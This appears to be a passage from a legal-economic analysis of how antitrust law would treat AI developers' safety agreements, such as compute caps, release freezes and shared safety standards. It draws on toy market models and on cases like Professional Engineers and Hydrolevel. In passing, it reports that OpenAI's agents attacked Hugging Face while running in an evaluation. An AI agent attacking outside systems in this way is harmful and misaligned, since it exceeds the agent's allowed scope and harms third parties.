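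When the cap takes effect, customers can still buy every model they could buy the day before. The effect on prices is less certain. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, 60,000 of them serving customers, and the cap leads it to move 20,000 more from training to service. Its capacity to serve customers rises by a third, and it may have to lower its prices to fill that capacity. The cap also allows the developer to make inference more efficient, which could lower its costs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such improvements can reduce inference costs immediately. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year, excluding hardware improvements. That figure comes from a small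 set of openly available models over a short period.

The cap could also raise prices, or slow their fall, if it delays better models that would have forced down the price of older ones.

Uncertainty about whether compute caps reduce output matters before a court decides to apply the per se rule. In *Broadcast Music*, the Supreme Court asked whether a practice appeared on its face to be one that would almost always restrict competition and decrease output. Developers could argue that nobody knows whether this is true of compute caps. Once a court applies the per se rule, however, *Socony-Vacuum* leaves them little room to defend the cap by arguing that prices never rose.

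This defense is awkward for companies that signed the cap to slow AI down, because a cap that doesn't delay better models fails in its purpose. The companies would have to concede that the cap makes customers wait for better models and argue that "output" means only the amount of service sold.

### What the same budget buys a year later

A fixed cap slows progress without stopping it, because developers learn to get more from each operation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the standard measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP will then be equivalent to 1.5×10^27 FLOP at today's efficiency, or to 3×10^27 if they become six times as efficient.

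Estimates of this gain range from about 1.6× to 60× a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6× when the amount of data and the size of the model stay the same. A 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023 estimates 3×, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6×. Epoch AI's best guess is 10×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60×.

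| Estimate | Gain per year | Value of 5×10^26 FLOP after one year, at today's efficiency | Time until it does the work of 5×10^27 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 8×10^26 | 4.9 years |
| 2024 study | 3× | 1.5×10^27 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 3×10^27 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 5×10^27 | 12 months |
| MIRI, upper end | 60× | 3×10^28 | 7 months |

These estimates partly measure different things. MIRI estimates how little compute developers need to match a capability someone has already reached, and includes improvements made after the main training run. A developer that is catching up can sometimes train a small model on a larger model's answers. If the cap bound every leading developer, they would have no larger new model to learn from, so the 60× figure probably overstates what they would gain at the frontier.

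Even 3× or 6× could be too high under a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. For example, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design called the LSTM grew as they used more compute. They estimate that two such changes explain 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they could account for. So part of what looks like steady invention may come from ever larger training runs, and a cap would stop that part. But their experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated to about 10^23, still thousands of times below the cap. Epoch AI also noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

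A plaintiff would do better to compare the capped developer with the same developer without a cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the most compute-intensive models at about five times a year. At that rate, an uncapped developer that starts at 5×10^26 FLOP would use 2.5×10^27 a year later. That run would be equivalent to 7.5×10^27 FLOP at today's efficiency if efficiency triples, and 1.5×10^28 if it rises sixfold. In either case, a run capped at 5×10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to one fifth as much. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore makes it hard to predict how good the capped model will be, but it has much less effect on estimates of how far the cap sets the developer back, unless the cap also slows that progress.

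The same arithmetic creates a legal problem for developers who want the cap to keep working. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could restrain advanced AI, explains that a compute threshold must come down as training becomes more efficient. After a year of sixfold gains, a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 8×10^25 to keep models at the capability it allows today. If rival developers met each year to set the new cap, they would have to discuss how capable a model they were willing to let one another build. The notes of those meetings would be much better evidence than the original clause that the developers had agreed to limit their products.

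### From the volume of use to training compute

Of the four limits, a limit on the volume of use is most clearly an output cap. It makes existing service scarcer, and a court could see the harm without a theory about future models. A release freeze is the next clearest, and the clearest of the limits that people actually propose for a slowdown, because it keeps a finished product from customers who would pay for it. A ceiling on capability also acts directly on the product, but it limits quality and lets each company sell as much as it likes. How a court would treat it depends partly on whether a developer could exceed the ceiling by adding a safeguard.

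The compute cap is the most open to argument. The macaroni and beef cases show that limiting an input instead of a product does not protect an agreement, but neither case concerned an input to research. The beef plan also removed capacity for supplying buyers, whereas a compute cap can free chips to serve them. If the developers' own documents showed that they had chosen 5×10^26 FLOP to keep the next generation of models off the market until a certain date, a court would have good reason to treat the cap like a release freeze. Without such evidence, a judge might hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar restraint automatically and might instead apply the quick look or the full rule of reason. A cap above anything the developers planned to train would restrict very little, so the plaintiffs would also want to see each company's training plans from before it signed.

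## Why firms gain from a quantity cap and usually pay for a safety standard

Courts are suspicious of quantity limits partly because competitors can all earn more if each sells less. A shared safety standard usually raises every member's costs, so firms have less financial reason to sign one. A simple economic model with four firms shows who gains and who loses from each kind of agreement.

### Four firms and one product

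Suppose four equal firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs 20 to supply. Each firm chooses how many units to sell, taking the other three firms' quantities as given. Economists call this Cournot competition.

If a firm sells q units and its rivals sell R units between them, the price is 100 − R − q and the firm's profit is

(80 − R − q) × q

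The firm earns the most when q = (80 − R) ÷ 2. Because the firms are equal, they all sell the same amount, so R = 3q and q = 16. Together the four firms sell 64 units at a price of 36. Each makes a profit of 16 per unit on 16 units, or 256.

The table compares this baseline with a cap and with a safety standard. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for their units minus what they paid. In this model, it equals half the square of total output.

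| Arrangement | Total output | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64 | 36 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Cap of 10 units per firm | 40 | 60 | 400 | 800 |
| Standard that adds 8 to unit cost and that buyers do not value | 57.6 | 42.4 | 207.4 | 1,659 |
| The same standard when buyers value it at 10 a unit | 65.6 | 44.4 | 269 | 2,152 |

Under the cap, each firm sells six fewer units but earns a profit of 40 on each unit it still sells. Together the firms sell 40 units, the quantity a monopolist would choose. Their combined profit rises by 576, while buyers lose 1,248. The difference of 672 is the gain that buyers and firms would have shared from the sales that no longer happen.

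Under the standard, buyers and firms both lose if buyers don't value the safeguard. The price rises by 6.4, which does not cover the extra cost of 8, and each firm sells less. Both sides gain if buyers value the safeguard at more than its cost of 8, for example at 10, and both lose if buyers value it at less.

The law treats caps and standards differently for an economic reason. Firms profit from a cap at buyers' expense, so their eagerness to sign one is no evidence that it does any good. They profit from a standard that raises all their costs equally only if buyers benefit too. If firms sign a standard that buyers won't pay for, they must have another reason, which may well be a sincere fear of accidents.

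*Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?* (Schinkel and Spiegel, 2017) describes an agreement among Dutch supermarkets, chicken farmers and meat processors to sell chicken raised in better conditions and take ordinary chicken off the shelves. The Dutch competition authority rejected the agreement, finding that shoppers would pay extra for the better chicken but would not benefit on balance. It also thought the supermarkets did not need to remove ordinary chicken.

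### What happens to a firm that acts alone

The same model shows why a firm that wants to slow down looks for an agreement. If one firm alone cuts its sales to 10 units, the other three each expand to 17.5. The price rises only to 37.5, so the cautious firm earns 175 instead of 256, while each rival earns 306.

An agreement solves this problem but gives each firm a reason to cheat. If the other three keep to the cap, the fourth can sell 25 units at a price of 45 and earn 625. The other three then earn 250 each, slightly less than they would with no agreement. Firms that agree to a cap therefore need to check on one another, as Felstead says of a pause.

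A firm that adopts the costly safeguard alone earns even less. Its profit falls to 92, while its rivals earn 310 each. If all the firms must adopt it, the firm earns 207. A developer that intends to install a safeguard anyway therefore has an honest reason to want a common rule, which would more than double its profit. A plaintiff could point out that the developer gains because its rivals' costs rise.

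### Adding harm to outsiders

So far the model leaves out people who neither buy nor sell the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack by an AI model's user. Suppose each unit sold does these outsiders harm worth h. Total welfare is then the firms' profits plus consumer surplus, minus the total harm. The safety standards considered below are the kind that buyers do not value.

| Arrangement | Total welfare |
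|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,072 − 64h |
| Cap of 10 units per firm | 2,400 − 40h |
| Standard that removes the harm | 2,488 |
| Standard that does not work | 2,488 − 57.6h |

The cap is better than the baseline when h exceeds 28, which is a large harm for a product that costs 20 to supply. The standard that removes the harm is better than the baseline when h exceeds about 9.1, and better than the cap at any value of h. In this model, therefore, someone who believes the safeguard works has no reason to prefer the cap.

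Many supporters of a slowdown think that nobody yet knows how to make a dangerous model safe. If the safeguard does nothing, the cap beats the standard once h exceeds about 5, because the cap at least reduces the number of harmful units. Both are still worse than the baseline when h is between 5 and 28, and above 28 the cap is the best of the three. Supporters of output caps and supporters of conduct standards therefore disagree partly about engineering.

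A court might not trust the firms to choose the cap themselves. Total welfare is highest at an output of 80 − h, where h is the harm each unit does to outsiders. If h is 28, that is 52 units, or 13 per firm. The firms earn most at 10 units each whether h is 28 or zero, because none of the harm falls on them. Whether a court may count that harm is a separate legal question.

### What the model leaves out

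The model's greatest weakness as a guide to AI is that it leaves out innovation. Its firms sell the same product forever, whereas frontier developers compete mainly by releasing better AI models. A release freeze delays those improvements, and the table has no column for that delay. The model also leaves out training costs, so it doesn't count the money that developers would save by agreeing to train less.

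The harm may also not grow with sales. If a thief could do enormous damage with one stolen copy of an AI model, limiting subscriptions would hardly help, but not training the model at all would prevent the theft. A compute cap may therefore do more good than the economic model implies.

The result for the standard depends on how the firms compete. If they set prices instead of quantities, four sellers of identical products would undercut one another until the price fell to their cost of 20 and nobody made a profit. A cap would then be even more attractive to them, and the standard would cost them nothing, because buyers would pay the full 8 through a higher price. Frontier developers do set prices, but their models differ enough that competition does not force their prices down to cost. They would probably share the cost of a standard with their customers.

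Schinkel and Spiegel add a simple form of innovation. In their model, two firms first decide how much to invest in making their products more sustainable, which buyers will pay more for, and then decide how much to sell. Firms that jointly choose investment but compete on output invest the least and leave buyers worse off than firms that compete on both. Firms that jointly limit output but compete on investment invest more than firms that compete on both. If safety takes the place of sustainability, these results are uncomfortable for supporters of shared standards.

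The table below applies their equations to illustrative values. Buyers value the basic product at up to 80 more than it costs to supply, the two products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), and the cost of investment is twice the minimum the model allows.

| What the two firms agree on | Sustainability of each product | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 2,482 |
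| Investment | 15.2 | 2,177 |
| Output | 26.7 | 1,896 |

A firm improves its product partly to take customers from its rival. When the two firms choose their investment together, they count the rival's loss as well as the gain, so they improve their products less. When they agree to limit output instead, each sale is more profitable, so each firm invests more to win it. Buyers are still worse off despite the extra investment, because they pay so much more.

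This is a weak argument for output caps. In the model, buyers can gain from a cap if the products are close enough substitutes and investment is cheap enough. But a follow-up paper, *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, finds that output agreements are not profitable for firms when they benefit consumers, so firms would not sign such agreements.

The finding about joint investment also has an exception that matters for AI. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, one firm's investment can help the other, for example by improving the whole industry's reputation. With the values in the table, firms invest more under an agreement than under competition if each gets more than a quarter of the benefit of its rival's work. Safety may well meet this condition, since an accident at one AI company could frighten customers away from all of them. The model does not include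 harm to people who never buy the product.

### Floors, ceilings and diesel exhaust

The effect of a standard depends on whether it is a ceiling, which members may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. The two firms in the second model can reduce their investment to 15.2 only if 15.2 is a ceiling. If it were a floor, each firm would invest 21.7 to compete with the other, and the agreement would change nothing. A floor above 21.7 would make both firms invest more.

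European carmakers agreed to limit how thoroughly their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. Many diesel cars remove nitrogen oxides by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust. Cleaning more thoroughly takes more AdBlue. If a 16-liter tank has to last 16,000 kilometers, the car can use only one liter per 1,000 kilometers, even if two would remove more pollution. A manufacturer that wanted cleaner exhaust would have to install a larger tank or ask drivers to refill it more often.

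Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to develop the technology. At these meetings, between June 2009 and October 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a chamber of commerce's copy of the European Commission's press release, explains that each company therefore knew its rivals would not clean exhaust much better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

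The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object because Article 101 expressly mentions limits on technical development. The companies disputed that they had carried out the agreement, but Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* notes that this therefore did not matter. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because this was its first cartel decision based only on technical development.

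The companies had claimed that their technical talks were not relevant to competition. According to Portolano's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, the Commission answered that carmakers advertise their environmental performance, and that the companies' own documents showed they thought customers cared about refills. AI developers advertise the safety of their models, so they would also have difficulty claiming that safety is a purely technical subject on which they don't compete.

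In a letter to the carmakers (*Case AT.40178*, 2021), the head of the European Commission's competition directorate said he saw no reason to pursue their other joint work on the same system. They could set minimum quality requirements for parts, since each company remained free to demand more. They could standardize the opening of the AdBlue tank so that any bottle would fit. They could also concentrate their joint work on one kind of cleaning system, as long as each could develop others by itself. The letter gives the directorate's views and is not a formal decision, but the questions it covers are unusually close to the questions AI developers would have.

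Suppose developers agree that outside experts will spend ten days trying to misuse each new model before its release. If the agreement says "at least ten days," a developer that wants a reputation for caution can test for thirty. An agreement on exactly ten days rules that out, so the other developers no longer have to worry about looking careless by comparison. Fixing the length could therefore make models less safe than competition would. Developers could reach the same result without writing it down, for example by telling one another that nobody plans to do more than the minimum.

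A compute cap is a ceiling however it is worded. The companies would say they are limiting a danger, while the carmakers limited protection from one. That is a real difference in purpose, but Article 101(1) does not distinguish between welcome and unwelcome technical development. The companies would have to use that difference to argue for an exemption under Article 101(3).

### The macaroni recipe

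The American macaroni manufacturers who agreed on a recipe that was half durum wheat also limited their competition on quality. The best macaroni is made entirely from durum, and consumers in the 1960s preferred it. According to the Seventh Circuit's *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1965), the association's 84 active members made 70 percent of the macaroni products sold in the United States and bought about 70 percent of the durum mills' output.

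In 1961 a drought reduced the durum crop while foreign buyers were purchasing more of it. The association first asked the Secretary of Agriculture to restrict exports, but he refused because this would have been unfair to the farmers. At a meeting in August, a milling company official warned that the mills would face "astronomical prices" if everyone kept using only durum. The manufacturers then met separately and resolved that, from September 1, the mills should offer the half-durum blend and the manufacturers should use it.

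The resolution called the blend a way "to maintain the highest quality possible" during the shortage, and the manufacturers described it in court as a reasonable response to a poor harvest. But the mills used about nine million fewer bushels of durum for the domestic market that year. Exporters bought 16 million bushels, and another five million remained unsold domestically at the end of the season. The Federal Trade Commission concluded that the manufacturers had cut their demand to match the supply to avoid bidding against one another or the exporters.

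The agreement lowered the price farmers got for their wheat and the quality of the macaroni consumers bought. The Seventh Circuit held it illegal per se, but noted that the Commission had not declared all product standards or all responses to scarcity illegal. If each manufacturer had decided for itself how much durum it could afford, some would have paid for a better product and charged more for it.

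An AI safety rule could also reduce demand for a scarce input. Suppose leading developers agree to limit how much data written by medical and scientific experts they use to train each model. They might say the limit keeps detailed information about dangerous viruses out of the models. If it also covered data written by experts in tax law, which has nothing to do with viruses, the experts could argue that the developers really wanted to pay them less.

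### Raising rivals' costs

The first model assumed that a standard costs every firm the same. In practice it rarely does, and when costs differ, some members may profit from a standard that buyers do not want. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The next table shows the same four firms, but with the fourth at a disadvantage.

| Effect of the standard | Price | Profit of each of the first three firms | Profit of the fourth firm | Consumer surplus |
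|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 36 | 256 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Adds 8 to every firm's unit cost | 42.4 | 207 | 207 | 1,659 |
| Adds 2 for the first three firms and 12 for the fourth | 39.6 | 310 | 58 | 1,824 |
| Costs the first three nothing and excludes the fourth | 40 | 400 | 0 | 1,800 |

When the standard adds 2 to the first three firms' costs and 12 to the fourth's, the first three earn more than before, although their own costs have risen. If the fourth firm can't meet the standard, the others earn 400 each, the same as under the cap, without agreeing on any quantity.

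The leading case on a safety code that helped a company against a newcomer is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, since a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the 1960s Hydrolevel introduced one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over a major customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

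John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter to ASME, which passed it to Hardin. He treated his reply as "unofficial," which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it.

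The reply warned that a device with a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. The warning was bad engineering, because a manufacturer could place the device high enough to stop the fuel in time even with the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen still told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. ASME clarified in 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets for salvage value, except the lawsuit.

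McDonnell & Miller used one letter about an existing rule, while the steel companies in *Allied Tube* had to win a vote. The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable because Hardin had acted with its apparent authority, even if he did not act to benefit ASME. The Court reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. It added that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation of a code with reasonable support in safety, so a committee that honestly rejects a dangerous product is in a different position.

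Justice Powell, one of three dissenters, wrote that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that triple damages for one dishonest answer could cripple a nonprofit organization. The 2004 statute on standards bodies reduced this danger for organizations that qualify and give notice. A small AI evaluator that does not qualify would still face it. It could protect itself by keeping employees of one developer away from decisions about another developer's model and by having a second person check each ruling.

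### Thresholds that some developers cannot meet

If-then commitments give companies more room for this kind of abuse than a boiler code does, because nobody knows exactly where a dangerous capability begins. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article by aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model clears it. The article gives no example of a developer doing so, and *Hydrolevel* is better evidence that this can happen. The article also describes large investments by Microsoft and Amazon in OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company that owns part of one developer would have a financial interest in a threshold even if it sold no frontier model of its own.

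Suppose three developers sit on a committee that sets capability X as a score on a test of hacking ability. Their models score about 60, and they have already installed safeguard Y. A fourth company is about to release a cheaper model that scores 55 but does not have Y. If the committee lowers the threshold from 70 to 50, the three members lose nothing and their competitor has to delay its release. The same threshold would look much less suspicious if independent scientists had chosen it before anyone knew the fourth company's score. A plaintiff would therefore want to know who proposed the threshold and what they knew about their rivals at the time.

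The members might also set X at 90, well above anything they or their rivals can reach, which would neither harm competition nor protect anyone.

Smaller developers may struggle to afford testing even when the threshold is fair. If a full evaluation costs $5 million, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 percent of it on testing one model, while a company with revenue of $20 million spends 25 percent. A standard can reduce this difference by using a cheap first test to decide which models need the full evaluation, or by charging each developer according to its size. A small company whose model can break into a power grid should still have to pay for safeguards, because a blackout is just as harmful when a small company's model causes it.

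Developers of downloadable, or open-weight, models cannot meet some safety standards, however much they spend. Suppose safeguard Y requires a developer to monitor users for misuse and to withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI can do this with models that run on servers they control, but an open-weight developer cannot, because it does not see what people do with their copies. The rule would exclude it as completely as the fourth firm in the last row of the table.

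Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket in April 2026, reports that some critics regard warnings about Anthropic's Mythos model as a pretext for not making it more widely available. There is a precedent for their view in GPT-2, which OpenAI first withheld as too dangerous and later released without the large-scale harm it had feared. Singh accepts that advanced models create real security risks, but she worries that the best practices of Project Glasswing, the coalition with early access to Mythos, could become industry standards that keep others out. Since her article appeared, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, which makes it harder to dismiss such risks as marketing.

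There is also a sound safety reason to treat open-weight models differently. A user who has downloaded one can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Excluding such a model may be right if it could help someone build a biological weapon. But it is hard to write a rule that excludes the model for this reason and not because it competes with those of the companies that wrote the rule.

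One way is to specify the result instead of the method. The safeguard rule could require evidence that outside experts with a budget of $1 million could not get the model to help with a biological attack, even after modifying any parts the public can modify. A company with a closed model might pass by monitoring its users and blocking dangerous requests. An open-weight developer might pass by leaving the relevant biology out of the training data. If its model failed, the developer could still challenge the rule in court, but it would have to explain why customers should be able to download a model that had helped the experts plan an attack.

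## Whether safety can justify a restraint on competition

If customers sued over a release freeze, the developers would want to argue that they agreed to it to prevent a disaster. Under the per se rule, the judge would not consider that argument. The rule of reason lets defendants justify a restraint, but American courts accept only justifications based on competition, and a product's danger usually doesn't qualify. The developers could defend the testing rule more easily, because they could say that it gives customers better models or more reliable information about the models.

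### Engineers who would not quote a price

The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges, factories and airports. Its code of ethics forbade them to compete on price. An engineer could not give a client any estimate, in dollars or days of work, that would let the client compare engineers before choosing one. The client picked an engineer by background and reputation, then discussed the fee. If a client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

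A city that wanted a bridge therefore could not ask three engineers what each would charge. It could get a second price only by breaking off talks with the first engineer and starting again with another.

The government sued in 1972, and the society defended its ban on safety grounds. It said that designing an economical and efficient structure takes skill and time, while a wasteful design is quick and cheap to draw. It argued that engineers who had to bid against one another would cut their fees and then their effort, and that clients would hire the lowest bidder regardless of ability, which would endanger the public.

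The trial judge never decided whether any of this was true, and the Supreme Court held that he did not need to. Justice Stevens explained that a court applying the rule of reason asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. It does not ask whether competition is good for the public, because Congress settled that when it passed the Sherman Act. An industry that considers itself an exception can ask Congress for an exemption.

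Stevens also thought the defense proved the government's case. The ban could protect the quality of engineering only by keeping fees above the level bidding would produce, and "if it had no such effect, it would not serve its intended purpose." Finally, he saw no way to limit the argument. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, so an exception for dangerous products "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

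Stevens's point about the purpose of the ban applies very closely to a release freeze, because a freeze can make people safer only by denying customers models that competition would have brought them.

The society also argued that the ban affected only the timing of competition, since the client could still bargain over the fee later, and it compared the ban to the grain exchange's rule in *Chicago Board of Trade*. Developers could similarly argue that a freeze only postpones their competition until May 30. The Court answered that bargaining with one engineer is no substitute for competition between several, and that the exchange's rule had helped competition. A customer who needs a better model in April would be in much the same position as the city that could see only one price.

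### What the engineers could still do

The Court left an individual engineer free to refuse to name a price until she understood the job, and a client free to ignore price. The society could also return to the lower court with a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Stevens wrote that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition, and a rule against deception does this because clients can compare bids only if the bids are honest.

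According to a footnote, courts had upheld safety-related restraints on marketing, provided the restraints had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or avoiding product liability. In one case it cites, *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), a maker of professional hair products would not let its dealers sell them to the general public. A developer could cite the footnote if it stopped its own resellers from offering a powerful model to anonymous users. The footnote is much less useful to rivals who restrict one another. And since it covers only restraints that do not harm competition, it does not let a court excuse such harm because of a gain in safety.

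Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the engineers' ban was illegal but did not want to rule out every justification other than a benefit to competition. A medical association's minimum standards of competence, he wrote, may reduce the number of doctors and still be important to the profession. AI developers would prefer his version of the rule, but he still found the ban "grossly overbroad" because it applied even when a client had given every engineer complete information about the project.

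### Dentists and college athletes

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from dentists who had agreed not to send x-rays to their patients' insurers. The insurers wanted the x-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. The dentists said x-rays alone can mislead, so an insurer might refuse to pay for treatment a patient needed. The Court took this to mean that customers who get the information they want will make dangerous choices with it, which was essentially the engineers' argument. The Court did not use the per se rule, but it still ruled against the dentists because their agreement had no procompetitive benefit to offset the harm.

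AI developers would get the same answer if they agreed to withhold safety test results from their customers on the grounds that, for example, a hospital might misread a score and buy the wrong model.

The dentists in *California Dental* had a better argument. Their association restricted advertisements about the quality of care and required anyone who advertised a discount to state the regular fee, the size of the discount and other details. A dentist who wanted to offer 10 percent off everything would have had to list the price of every service. The FTC thought this suppressed price advertising. The Supreme Court reasoned, by five votes to four, that patients can't easily check a dentist's claims, so strict advertising rules might make it easier for them to compare dentists. The Court did not find that the rules had this effect, and it sent the case back for a fuller inquiry. In 2000 the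 appeals court told the FTC to drop the case because the agency had not proved that the rules did more harm than good.

These dentists said that patients could choose better if advertisements were accurate, not that patients would be better off with less competition. The proposal for a professional code in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* relies on the same idea.

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court confirmed that an admirable social purpose is not enough to justify a restraint on competition. College athletes had challenged the NCAA's limits on what universities could give them, and the NCAA asked for lenient treatment partly because its rules served higher education. Justice Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous Court that the justices had "regularly refused" such requests, citing the cases of the engineers and the appointed lawyers as examples.

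The lower courts accepted one of the NCAA's reasons for limiting pay, which was that some viewers like college sports because the players are not professionals. Limits on pay could therefore preserve a product those viewers wanted. But the trial judge found that the NCAA could preserve it without restricting education-related benefits, such as scholarships for graduate school, and the Supreme Court upheld her order against those restrictions.

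| Reason the developers might give | Closest case | Would an American court probably count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can compare models that have all passed the same tests. | *California Dental* | Yes |
| A common rule stops developers from exaggerating how safe their models are. | *California Dental*; the narrower rule suggested in *Professional Engineers* | Yes |
| Customers would choose dangerous models if they could. | *Indiana Federation of Dentists* | No |
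| Competition makes developers careless. | *Professional Engineers* | No |
| A slowdown gives society time to prepare. | *Alston* | No |

Courts can be generous about what counts as a benefit to customers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Ivy League universities had agreed to give financial aid only according to need and not to outbid one another for the same students. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Third Circuit ordered a fuller trial, partly because the agreement might have improved the quality of education and given poorer students more choice. MIT could also describe its social purpose as a benefit to its customers, and a lawyer defending an AI safety standard would try to do the same.

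### Harm to people who buy nothing

This defense is fairly easy to make for boilers and wiring. Bad wiring can burn down the house of the person who paid for it, and an exploding boiler can kill the factory owner's own workers. Buyers want to avoid these accidents, so they would pay for the information a safety certificate provides. Neighbors and other outsiders benefit too, but the defense does not depend on them.

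With AI, much of the feared harm falls on people who are not customers. A hospital gains directly from a safeguard that keeps a model from revealing patient records, but almost nothing from one that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a virus. The second safeguard may even hurt the hospital if it also blocks legitimate questions about infections. The stranger is also a customer and would prefer a model without the safeguard. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, so no buyer could have prevented the attack by choosing a safer product.

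Suppose customers prove that the safeguard rule raised the price of a subscription by $2 a month because developers had to pay for monitoring. The developers must then give a procompetitive reason for the rule. If the monitoring mainly protects people who have no subscription, a court that follows *Professional Engineers* may refuse to count that benefit. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the decision arguably bars courts from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefits.

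Even benefits to buyers in a different market are a controversial justification for restraining competition. In *Alston*, the pay limits harmed athletes, while the NCAA's accepted justification concerned viewers. The athletes did not dispute that gains to viewers could justify harm to athletes, so the Court did not decide the point. The potential victims of an AI-designed virus are even further removed from the restrained market, because they are not buying or selling in any relevant market.

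Most AI standards would probably never need a justification, because plaintiffs usually fail to prove harm to competition. But if an AI standard and an electrical code both raised prices by 5 percent, the electrical code would be easier to defend.

When Stevens rejected an exception for dangerous products in *Professional Engineers*, he mentioned harm to "the public at large," so the Court had in mind people like the drivers on a bridge, who did not hire its engineer. Supporters of a slowdown would therefore hurt their case by pointing to the harm to such outsiders. A catastrophe caused by AI could be far worse than a collapsed bridge, which is why Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient. But under the decision's reasoning, only Congress may decide that competition is too dangerous, whatever the size of the danger. In the previous section's four-firm model, an output cap was better than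 unrestricted competition once the harm to outsiders exceeded 28 per unit, but a court that follows *Professional Engineers* would not let the firms justify a cap by proving that the harm is that large.

### How safety can enlarge demand

Developers can reasonably reply that harm to outsiders eventually hurts customers too. After a serious AI attack on a power grid, governments might suspend similar models, insurers might refuse to cover their users, and cautious businesses might stop buying. A standard that prevents such an attack keeps the product available and makes people more willing to rely on it. Courts do recognize more and better sales as a procompetitive benefit.

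A company that pays $1 million a year for an AI service might get $3 million of value from it. If an accident led to a six-month suspension of the service, the company would lose about $1 million in net benefit. If shared tests reduced the chance of such an accident from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, they would be worth $30,000 a year to the company. It would be better off with the tests even if they raised its bill by 2 percent, or $20,000.

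An accident at one company could hurt the whole industry, so each developer benefits from its rivals' tests as well as its own, which is a reason for a common rule. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electric utilities set up a joint institute to evaluate nuclear plants, because another accident anywhere could have threatened all of them. Most of those utilities were regional monopolies, however, so they gave up very little competition.

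The reply covers only part of the harm. If the attack on the grid cost the public $10 billion, that loss would count only to the extent that it led to a suspension or frightened buyers. A disaster that people never traced to an AI model might not affect demand.

Harm to outsiders can also affect the market through victims' lawsuits. If a safeguard costs a developer $8 per customer and saves it $10 in expected damages, it lowers the developer's costs and perhaps its prices. But the developer then has a reason to install the safeguard without any agreement, and a plaintiff would say so at the third step of the rule of reason. The argument for a common rule is stronger when damages would exceed what a developer could pay, because a company has less reason to prevent damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

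A release freeze might also prevent an accident that would frighten customers away. The engineers could have made a similar argument, since bridge collapses would presumably reduce demand for new bridges. But a freeze protects future demand by refusing to meet present demand, and it withholds safe models along with dangerous ones. A plaintiff could answer that tests would identify the dangerous models and let customers have the rest. The developers would then need to show that no available test could do this, as some of them may sincerely believe.

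### Washing machines

European law gives companies more room to argue that safety justifies a restriction on competition, because Article 101(3) lets them defend a restriction by its benefits. Two authorities have applied that provision to agreements meant mainly to reduce pollution, which also harms people who buy nothing from the polluter.

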